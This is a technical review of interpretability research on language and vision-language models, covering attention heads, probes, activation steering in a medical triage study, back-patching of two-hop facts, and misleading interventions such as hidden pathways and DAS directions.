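Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate attention weights and may do different jobs. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for heads that specialise in one of eight functions, such as recognising colours and shapes, recognising objects or doing arithmetic. They broke complex questions into simpler ones, each needing one function, and trained a probe on each head's output to identify which function the model was using. For each function, they then reduced the output of the 10 per cent of heads with the most accurate probes almost to zero.

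These heads matter far more than random ones for questions about basic features such as colour and shape. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30 per cent on such questions with these heads suppressed and 83 per cent with an equal number of random heads suppressed. For InternVL3-8B, the scores were 69 and 92 per cent.

The results on other benchmarks were much less consistent. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after each intervention. OK-VQA questions combine a picture with everyday knowledge, and CLEVR-Math questions involve arithmetic about simple scenes.

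| Model | OK-VQA, object-recognition heads suppressed | CLEVR-Math, arithmetic heads suppressed | OK-VQA, object-recognition heads raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 | 62.5 → 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 | 66.0 → 67.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 | 58.5 → 61.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 | 67.0 → 67.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 | 29.0 → 29.5 |
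| Gemma 4B | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 | 31.5 → 33.0 |

Jiang and colleagues describe a significant drop across all models, but on OK-VQA only one of the six models collapsed, and two did slightly better. The other models may have redundant heads, or the probes may have selected heads that respond to the type of question rather than carry information about the picture.

To raise a head, they shifted its output towards its average for correctly answered questions and away from that for wrong ones. The gains on OK-VQA were small. If they used 200 questions, as they did when suppressing heads, the best result was six more correct answers and the worst was one fewer. They don't report raising random heads for comparison.

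Suppressing a head can't show that it was too weak when the model answered incorrectly. Amplifying heads can provide evidence about this, but it had very little effect.

### When the model doesn't know the fact

None of these interventions can supply knowledge that the model lacks. Answering a question like "What area is this insect native to?" requires both identifying the insect and knowing where it is from. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these failures by asking further questions. For a picture of a pale tussock moth, they ask whether it shows that species, then ask the same about three others. They count the moth as recognised if the model says yes only to the correct name. If the model recognised the moth but answered the original question wrongly, they repeat that question with the name included.

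If a model answers correctly once it has the name, it had already identified the moth and stored the fact, but failed to connect them. This is the closest equivalent to encoded but unused evidence. Across four models, it happened on 13 to 21 per cent of questions about plants and animals and 14 to 21 per cent of questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The models more often failed even with the name, on 51 to 64 per cent of the plant and animal questions and 37 to 38 per cent of the others. Most of the errors therefore have a different cause from those Veikherman and colleagues found for colours, materials and shapes, which require no outside knowledge.

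Vo and colleagues caution that their categories describe how a model responds to these tests and don't prove what caused an error. For example, a model might recognise a moth well enough to confirm its name when asked, but not well enough to retrieve facts about it.

They also trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model answers, and used the prediction to choose a remedy. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Much of this gain came from questions for which GPT-5 provided the missing fact, so it is weak evidence that the probes diagnosed the failures correctly. A comparison in which GPT-5 helps on every question would show how much the choice of remedy contributed. The probes were also poor at separating facts the model didn't know from facts it knew but couldn't retrieve, scoring 53.5 when random guessing scored 49.8.

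*See, Think, Use* (2026) also works without access to activations. It classifies each error as a failure to see the evidence, reason about it or use it in the answer. To do this, it asks extra questions and varies how many visual tokens and how much reasoning the model gets.

### What an attention map can show

An attention map is good evidence of where information could have come from. Veikherman and colleagues measured the attention from the word for an object to each part of the picture. A simple classifier using only these weights could tell the object's region from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen.

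The same attention weights were much less informative about what the model had encoded there. A classifier using attention from the words for possible colours could tell the object's actual colour from others with an AUC of 0.83 for LLaVA and 0.82 for Qwen. VELens, which reads the visual tokens themselves, reached 0.97 and 0.94. For shape, attention gave AUCs of 0.69 and 0.73.

A focused attention map also doesn't mean that the answer is right. Mann and colleagues found no relationship between correctness and the number of separate regions in the map, and the correlation between correctness and how widely the attention was spread was −0.012. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that attention goes to the right region in wrong answers too, since attention that looks the same in both cases can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

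Attention does contain some information about errors. Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA, and it predicted whether answers were right with an AUC of 0.725. But a person couldn't see the pattern it used by looking at a heat map, and a probe on the activations of a single layer reached 0.956. The advantage of activations was specific to the model, since the best such probe for PaliGemma reached only 0.738.

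One of their examples shows that an attention map can be misleading. Asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma concentrated its attention on a single region and wrongly answered "No". The logit lens showed support for "Yes" growing over the first ten layers before a later layer suppressed it, which the attention map would not have revealed.

*PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions about objects that aren't in the picture. Average accuracy was 72.8 per cent for ordinary absent objects but 43.5 per cent when the absent object resembled a visible one. The models kept attending strongly to the look-alike while they reasoned and answered. A model might produce much the same attention map if it were examining the look-alike in order to reject the question.

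Testing whether an answer depends on a connection in the attention map requires blocking that connection. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues block attention from one group of positions to another over several layers and measure how much of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remains. In the traffic light example, the map could be bright at the light even if the visual tokens hold no colour, or if "red" reached the text but was outweighed by something else. It could also be dim there because the text had already picked up the colour in an earlier layer. Blocking attention to the light would show whether the answer depends on that connection. Replacing the light's tokens with those from a clearer picture of a red light would show whether the later layers respond to the colour when they receive it.

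## Missed emergencies in a medical triage test

The gap between what probes can read and what interventions can correct also appears in medical triage. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two language models 400 patient messages and tried four ways of changing activations to correct the hazards that the models missed. Probes on one model separated hazardous from harmless messages almost perfectly, but the best intervention corrected only 24 per cent of the hazards that model missed. Basu and colleagues conclude that such methods may be fundamentally limited, but their data support a weaker conclusion, partly because none of the interventions changed activations along the direction that the probe had found.

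### How the study counted a miss

A physician wrote 200 of the messages, 132 of which contain hazards such as drug interactions, overdoses and obstetric emergencies. The other 200 are real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contain hazards. The models answered in free text. A program then searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted a hazard as missed if it found none.

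By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless messages. Steerling-8B caught 51 hazards (35 per cent) and raised false alarms on 78 harmless messages (30 per cent), so it flagged hazards only slightly more often than harmless messages.

Many of Qwen's misses were probably correct answers scored as wrong because of their wording. The prompt said a care coordinator had shared the message, so a natural reply is "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't recognise. When the answers were scored with a better list of phrases, Qwen caught 73 per cent of the hazards, leaving 39 misses instead of 79. Another 21 of the physician's hazards concern privacy, and the original list has no phrases about privacy.

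Basu and colleagues argue that the phrase list doesn't bias the comparison, because they applied it to answers both with and without the intervention. I don't think applying it to both is enough to rule out bias. If half the misses were already acceptable answers, an intervention could be counted as correcting one just for changing "the patient's provider" to "your provider".

### What the probe could have read

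The probes were logistic regressions on Qwen's activations, averaged over all the input tokens. The best one, at layer 23, classified 96 per cent of the messages correctly, while Qwen's answers were correct for 70 per cent, a gap of 26 percentage points. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 points between knowledge and action, which they get by subtracting Qwen's 45 per cent detection rate from the probe's AUC of 0.982. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison, because an AUC measures how well the probe ranks emergencies above other messages, while a detection rate depends on how readily the model flags an emergency.

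The probe may also have used the source of the message. A rule that calls every physician-written message hazardous and every real one harmless would be right 80 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.83. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers of malicious prompts learn shortcuts from their datasets, including when they use sparse-autoencoder features. Basu and colleagues don't report their probe's performance separately for physician-written and real messages.

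We can still calculate a lower limit. The 144 hazards and 256 harmless messages form 36,864 pairs, and an AUC of 0.9816 (the unrounded figure) means that the probe ranked about 680 of them wrongly. The physician wrote both messages in 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if all the wrongly ranked pairs were among these, the AUC for physician-written messages would be

1 − 680/8,976 = 0.92.

The source of the messages therefore can't explain the whole result. For the real messages, which form only 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs, the same calculation guarantees an AUC of only 0.70. (These limits are approximate if the reported AUC is an average over the five rounds of cross-validation.)

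The probe already had an AUC of 0.96 at layer 0, the earliest layer tested. It therefore needed little of the network's processing to tell the messages apart, and words like "overdose" may have been enough. Comparing it with a classifier that only counts words would show how much the probe adds. If the classifier did nearly as well, the probe's accuracy would reveal little about what Qwen had computed.

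### Changing Steerling's concepts

Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model that generates text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that it splits the final hidden state into three parts before predicting words:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is a similar sum for unnamed concepts the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each concept adds a known amount to every word's score. Basu and colleagues describe the 33,732 named concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues say they also cover subjects such as law, technology and philosophy.

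For each message, Basu and colleagues chose 20 concepts whose average activations differed most between caught and missed hazards, and set them to a fixed value between 0 and 1. A value of 0 worked best, which suppresses the "hazard" concepts instead of raising them. The table compares this with the other interventions. The Steerling counts cover only the physician-written hazards.

| Model and intervention | Misses fixed | Detections broken | Net |
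|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to a high value seen in caught cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, sparse-autoencoder units raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
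| Qwen, push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen, random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random push, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Suppressing random concepts fixed more misses than suppressing the chosen hazard concepts, perhaps because both interventions partly randomised the model's answers. If an intervention gave every hazard the same chance q of being flagged, whether or not the model had caught it before, it would fix a share q of the misses and break a share 1 − q of the detections, so the two shares would add up to 100 per cent. They add up to 92 per cent for random concepts and 73 per cent for hazard concepts. Much of the apparent correction may therefore amount to asking an unreliable model again. Running the unaltered model a second time with a different random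 seed would test this, but Basu and colleagues report no such run.

The chosen concepts were also almost useless for predicting which hazards Steerling would catch, since their average activation was 0.053 for caught hazards and 0.051 for missed ones. Setting them to 1, far above the highest activation of any concept in the data (0.628), probably produces an off-distribution activation. Basu and colleagues ranked concepts by the absolute difference between caught and missed cases, so some of the 20 may have been more active in the missed cases, and raising them all would push those in the wrong direction.

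Madsen and colleagues steer the same model differently. They add a concept's direction to the hidden state at every layer from a chosen one onwards, whereas Basu and colleagues change only the concept weights, after the transformer layers have finished. Madsen and colleagues also adjust the strength for each concept:

strength = τ / (largest increase in any word's score per unit of the direction).

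Suppose a unit push for one concept raises the score of the word it affects most by 0.5, and a unit push for another concept raises the score of its most affected word by 2. A target τ of 4 then gives strengths of 8 and 2, respectively. A fixed concept weight doesn't compensate for such differences.

There is some evidence that Steerling's concepts can control its output. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), by Guide Labs, which built the model, reports that changing these concepts reduced harmful answers from 80 to 29 per cent on a set of harmful prompts. One of the two techniques copies the concept activations of the reply "I cannot help with that" into the run. This could produce a refusal whatever the user had asked, and Guide Labs does not report how many harmless requests the altered model refused. Refusing harmful prompts is also easier than triage, since the same reply is right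 for every prompt.

### Sparse-autoencoder units that changed nothing

Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 of Qwen and found 3,695 units whose activations differed between hazardous and harmless messages. They set the top 20 to their average level in caught hazards, then to double that level. Neither change made Qwen catch a hazard it had missed or miss one it had caught, and changing random units didn't either.

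Later layers may have compensated for the change, as they suggest, but the autoencoder was a poor one to test. They trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 units. On average 1,455 units were active at a time, so the representation was barely sparse, and the 20 units they changed were a tiny part of it. The 3,695 "hazard" units may also respond to the source of the message, since the comparison has the same imbalance as the probe's.

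A complete absence of effects is suspicious. An autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations exactly, so passing them through it would normally change a few answers even if no units were changed. If the generated text was identical word for word, the intervention may not have reached the rest of the network. Basu and colleagues could check this by comparing the texts, or by running a positive control, an intervention they already know should change the output.

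Other work suggests that the choice of units matters. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to steer models that write reports on medical images, and selects units by their measured effect on clinical errors rather than their correlation with a label. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that steering with sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Neither paper repeats the triage test, but both give reason not to reject the method on that test's null result alone.

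### Pushing Qwen towards the hazards it caught

The last two methods are nearly the same. In both, Basu and colleagues took the mean difference between the 65 hazards Qwen caught and the 79 it missed, and scaled it to length 1:

v = (mean of caught − mean of missed) / length of the difference.

They then added a multiple of v at the last token, which they call "activation patching" at layer 22 and steering with a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23. Activation patching usually means copying activations from another run, which neither method does. Both methods are the same kind of intervention, so the study tested three kinds rather than four.

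Basu and colleagues used the logit lens to choose layer 22, where the ranks of words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" differed most between caught and missed hazards. Even there, the words' average rank was about 103,000 out of 152,064 in both groups. At the final layer, it was still 13,380 for caught hazards. Basu and colleagues infer that Qwen represents hazards in a distributed way. But they applied the lens just before the answer, where it predicts the answer's first word. Few answers would begin with "ambulance", so such words could rank low there however Qwen represents hazards.

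At strength 1, the pushes did no better than a random one. At strength 5, the push at layer 23 had a net gain of 10, while a random push of the same size had a net loss of 6. The best result, at strength 10, has no random control because Basu and colleagues ran out of their four hours of computing time. It would be surprising if a random push had done as well at strength 10, given the result at strength 5, but random directions vary and they appear to have tried only one.

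There are two reasons to expect a smaller gain on new messages. First, Basu and colleagues calculated v from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. With 3,584 activations per layer, an average over so few cases partly reflects quirks of those particular cases. Second, the baseline answers used random sampling, while the answers with a push always used the most probable word. If Basu and colleagues compared the two directly, some answers may have changed only because of this difference in sampling.

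The direction v also separates caught hazards from missed ones, while the probe's direction separates hazards from harmless messages. The cosine between the two directions was 0.50. Given the problem with the phrase list, v may partly represent addressing the patient as "you". Nobody pushed along the probe's direction, so the experiment can't show whether Qwen's answers depend on it.

### Counting what a correction breaks

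This study is more informative than most of the earlier ones because it reports the answers the intervention broke as well as those it fixed. With Steerling, the intervention lowered the number of hazards caught from 47 to 39, but reporting only the 17 corrections would have made this look like modest progress.

The balance depends on how good the model already is. If an intervention fixes a share f of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones, and the model was right a share p of the time, it helps only if

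f(1 − p) > bp.

At strength 10, f is 0.241 and b is 0.062, so the gain disappears once p exceeds 0.80. A model that already caught 90 per cent of the hazards would do worse with an intervention with the same rates.

However, the table covers only answers about hazards. A push that simply made Qwen recommend a doctor more often would fix misses and break few detections, but it would also cause false alarms on harmless messages. Basu and colleagues don't report false alarms after the push. Qwen originally cleared 216 harmless messages, and if the push turned 15 of those (7 per cent) into false alarms, it would cancel the net gain of 15 right answers. The push might still be worthwhile, because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm, but we can't tell without the number of false alarms. That number is especially important in practice because most real messages are harmless.

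### What a failed correction can mean

A correction may fail because the intervention used the wrong direction, so failure alone doesn't show that the model has knowledge it doesn't use. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe distinguished them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. But pushing the activations along the mean difference between the two groups made the model invent more answers instead of fewer.

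Galeone and colleagues had more success when they rotated another detection direction by 15 degrees towards one that favours refusal words such as "No" and "cannot". Refusals rose from 13 to 60 per cent on questions about invented things that sound plausible, while the model wrongly refused only 1.8 per cent of questions about real things. A push that only favoured refusal would probably have caused more wrong refusals, so the model's information about what exists seems to have influenced the result. If they had stopped after the first direction, they might have concluded that this information was unusable.

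A low cosine between a probe's direction and a steering direction, like the values of 0.01 to 0.09 in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), doesn't show that the model ignores what the probe detects. The probe may have found one of many directions that work for detection. Galeone and colleagues, for example, found two directions that both detected invented things almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

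One direction may also be too small a part of the relevant state. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a direction associated with an action made an agent choose that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, exactly as often as adding a random direction did. Replacing the activations over the last 12 tokens of its reasoning with those from another run produced the intended action in 20.8 per cent of cases. So those activations affected the choice, although the single-direction test did not detect this. But replacing the whole state also carries over everything else from the other run, so it is harder to tell what caused the change.

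The strength may be wrong too. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that controls whether Gemma wraps its output in code markers. It had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and worked every time above 3.5, while none of 100 random directions worked. If they had stopped at 2, they would have wrongly concluded that the direction had no effect. In the triage test, the net gain was still rising at strength 10, the highest that Basu and colleagues tried, so their 24 per cent isn't an upper limit even for this one direction.

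Some errors are harder to change by steering than others. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions the models had answered wrongly. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when it kept giving the same wrong answer. Reporting how close each missed hazard was to being flagged would show whether the remaining 76 per cent needed stronger or different steering.

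### Where the urgency gets lost

The intervention can also be in the wrong place. The triage probe averaged over all the input tokens, but the pushes changed only the last one. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined this difference in three models on 60 other patient cases. They trained probes to tell whether a case needed emergency care, first from the description of the case and then from the token just before a multiple-choice answer.

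| Model | AUC in the case description | AUC just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 |

In Qwen3-8B, the probe could detect the urgency from the description but did no better than chance just before the answer. If the same happens in Qwen 2.5, the model may fail to carry the information to the last token, where it produces its answer. A better direction at that token might still force the right answer, but it would supply the urgency from outside instead of making the model use what it had encoded. However, the Qwen3 probe used sparse-autoencoder features that left out about a third of the activations' content, so it may have missed information that was still present just before the answer.

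Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found errors that had little to do with urgency. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55 per cent of cases when it had to choose a letter and 72 per cent when it answered freely. Shuffling which letter stood for which recommendation raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 70 per cent. Most of the difference therefore came from how the options were lettered, and looking for missing medical features would have led to the wrong explanation. The two other models did slightly worse when answering freely, so free-text answers are not always more accurate.

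Their own interventions changed at most 2 of Gemma 3 4B's 60 multiple-choice answers, which they regard as consistent with the results of Basu and colleagues. But these interventions targeted features associated with the answer format, so the result doesn't independently confirm that changing a model's representation of urgency fails. They propose patching activations between matched cases as the next test.

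Researchers could adapt that test to the original study by writing pairs of messages that differ in one fact, such as whether the patient is allergic to a prescribed drug, and keeping the pairs where Qwen flags neither message. They would first check that a probe trained on other messages can tell the two apart. Then, in the missed allergy message, they would replace the activations at the differing words with those from a message where Qwen does flag the allergy. If this corrected the answer, Qwen can use a strong enough signal about the allergy, and the signal in the missed case was probably too weak or in the wrong form. If copying activations at the answer token worked but copying them at the differing words didn't, the information was probably getting lost between those words and the answer token.

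### Are the limits fundamental?

Basu and colleagues tested two small models on one task, using single-layer interventions in Qwen and overrides at the bottleneck in Steerling. They acknowledge most of these limits and suggest changing several layers at once or retraining the model. Their results are good evidence that near-perfect probe accuracy doesn't guarantee an easy correction, but not that correction is impossible. Galeone and colleagues' success with output format clearly shows that changing activations during a run can work reliably.

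Basu and colleagues' most practical suggestion is that a hospital could use the probe as a separate alarm and send flagged messages to a person, instead of trying to correct Qwen. This would work even if Qwen never used the information that the probe detects, but the probe would have to work on real messages. The study included only 12 real hazards, and its results guarantee no more than an AUC of 0.70 for them.

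## Corrections that work for the wrong reason

In the triage study, corrections may have failed because the researchers changed the activations in the wrong direction or at the wrong token. A successful correction can be just as misleading. Someone who tries hundreds of changes may find one that works by luck. A change can also work by putting the network into a state that no real input produces, or by acting through units that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

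### Hundreds of attempts at one question

Language models often fail on questions that combine two facts, even when they answer correctly about each fact separately. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They selected cases in which a model correctly named John Lennon as the song's performer and Yoko Ono as his spouse when prompted separately, but didn't complete the combined prompt with "Yoko Ono".

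Biran and colleagues then tried back-patching. They recorded the activations at one token in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted them at the same token in an earlier layer, so the layers in between processed them a second time. They did this at the end of "Imagine" and, separately, at the end of the prompt. Across six models, 32 to 66 per cent of the failed prompts had at least one pair of layers for which back-patching produced the right answer.

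A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 such pairs. Suppose each pair had a 0.2 per cent chance of giving the right answer by accident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.998⁴⁹⁶ = 63 per cent.

The 0.2 per cent is only an illustration. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so real pairs aren't independent and would produce fewer hits at the same rate. A random disturbance also seems unlikely to produce a particular name. But these models had learned both facts, so the right answer may have scored only slightly below the wrong one, as it did for at least one of the LSTM's verbs.

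Back-patching also "succeeded" on every prompt that the models had already answered correctly. A single working pair was enough to count as a success, and some pairs may change very little, so this result doesn't show that back-patching is harmless.

Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't practical for answering questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance. Choosing them in advance would also make the experiment fairer. One could pick the best pair of layers on half of the prompts, then count how many answers it corrects and breaks on the other half. As a control, one could try all 496 pairs with activations from an unrelated prompt and see how often "Yoko Ono" still appears.

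### Too late or too weak?

Biran and colleagues think the models often complete the first step too late. They inserted activations into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what those activations encode. "John Lennon" usually appeared in early layers at the end of "Imagine", and "Yoko Ono" in later layers at the end of the prompt. If Lennon's name emerges late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. Back-patching would help by returning his name to earlier layers that do.

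The timing only partly supports this. In four of the six models, the intermediate name first appeared later on failed prompts than on successful ones, for example at layer 11.9 instead of 8.9 on average in LLaMA 3 8B. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) suggest that the early layers recall the needed knowledge too weakly, and that back-patching strengthens the recall. They examined questions with up to four steps that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. Where they could decode both the first intermediate name and the final answer, the answer appeared first in 37 per cent of two-step questions, 46 per cent of three-step questions and 70 per cent of four-step questions. This is hard to explain if the model always completes one step before starting the next. But on average the intermediate name still came first in two-step questions,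 the kind Biran and colleagues studied. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the back-patching experiment, so their explanation remains untested.

Successful back-patching is consistent with both explanations. Lennon's name may arrive too late, meaning the model has encoded it but can't use it, or recall may be too weak, meaning some activations are insufficient. One could compare failed prompts where the name appears early with those where it appears late. If back-patching helps equally often in both groups, lateness is probably not the main problem.

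### States that no real input produces

Even a correction chosen in advance can put the network into a state that real inputs don't produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) classify departures from real activations as harmless or "pernicious" (harmful). A departure is harmless if later layers don't use it, as with the grass unit in the toy zebra classifier. It can be harmful if it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs but affects the output when activated.

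Their synthetic example has four activations, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two real examples. To turn B into A, Grant and colleagues add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Example | Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
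|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The change works on both examples of B, so counting successes would hide the fact that the two scores come from different sources. On the first example, the whole score comes from u₃, which is inactive for every real example. On the second, it comes from u₁, at a level that is normal for class A.

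Through a hidden pathway, a correction that looks safe in one context can also cause mistakes in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and an extra input from the context. For the first example of B, the extra input normally has to exceed 1.25 before the network answers C. After the correction, 0.75 is enough.

Interventions often produce unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a mean difference, passing activations through a sparse autoencoder, and patching along learned directions. With all three, the changed activations were further from real ones than two sets of real activations were from each other. They also proved that swapping single activations between real examples will eventually produce an unnatural combination for almost any shape of data. For instance, if real activations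 fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

A correction that works through a hidden pathway doesn't explain why the network made a mistake, because that pathway played no part in the mistake. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

### A direction that the network never uses

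To test whether a direction carries a feature, researchers often copy only the part of the activations along that direction from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can change the output as expected even if the network doesn't use the direction. This can happen when the direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but is the same for every real input.

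Their toy network copies its input x to its output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + 1h₃

The third unit does the copying, and the misleading direction involves only the other two, so we can draw it in a plane. An input of 1 puts (h₁, h₂) at (1, 0), and an input of 5 puts it at (5, 0). Copying h₁ from the second run into the first has no effect, because its weight is zero. Copying h₂ has no effect either, because it is 0 in both runs. But copying along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 adds

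(5/√2 − 1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2),

which moves the first run to (3, 2). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. The difference between the inputs came from h₁, and its effect on the output came from h₂.

The smallest corrective change would leave h₁ alone, but it could still mislead us. Because h₂ has the largest weight, raising it is the sparsest way to increase y. We would then call h₂ insufficient, although no input ever activates it.

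Transformers have many disconnected directions. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP, which processes each position separately, computes 3,072 activations and reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the answer as intended.

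They searched in the MLP at layer 8 and in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Patched activations | Preference removed (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
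| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and copying the entire MLP layer didn't weaken the preference. The residual-stream direction showed neither problem. Makelov and colleagues found a similar problem with factual recall in the larger GPT2-XL. Patching along one MLP direction made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part.

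### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test also rejects good directions. The paper applies the test to h₃, the unit that does the copying in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching with h₃ raises it to 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

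The same calculation leaves the misleading diagonal with 40 per cent. If we instead rescale what remains to length 1, both directions have their full effect, because the network has only one output and both remainders point along its weights. Rescaling removes the problem here, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the result for h₃ worse. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. This objection is weaker for the real experiment, because a GPT-2 MLP has 768 outputs and removing the disconnected part no longer leaves every direction the same.

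Wu and colleagues also argue that finding a direction that changes only 4 per cent of answers amounts to finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect significant because several parts of the model contribute to the same answer, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself. Both groups found much better directions in the residual stream.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction could force one answer without representing anything general. The later conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), states that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

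Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because they consider such directions an ordinary part of how networks represent information. For explaining a mistake, the comparison with the whole layer matters more than the word. If copying everything in a layer doesn't change the answer, changing it by copying along one direction is poor evidence that the layer ordinarily determines the answer.

### Limits, controls and reverse tests

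One remedy is to limit corrections to values that real inputs produce, as Abid and colleagues did with their bounds on concept weights. In the example with u₃, restricting each activation to its ordinary range would change −0.5 to 0, removing the false success and leaving the other correction intact. Grant and colleagues suggest moving the activations to the nearest mixture of real class-A examples instead. This removes both the false success and the other one, because both corrections become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0. Restricting each activation to its range still allows unnatural combinations, such as (1, 1) in the disc example, where both coordinates are within their ordinary ranges.

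Grant and colleagues also trained DAS with a penalty for changed activations that were far from the average of real activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the changed activations more natural without reducing accuracy. They caution that the penalty lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

Random controls, like those in the triage study, are less useful for ruling out hidden pathways, because an optimised search is much more likely to find one than a random push is. A better control is to repeat the search somewhere it shouldn't succeed. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger than the original's. Finding such a direction in the trained MLP is therefore weak evidence of what the MLP learned.

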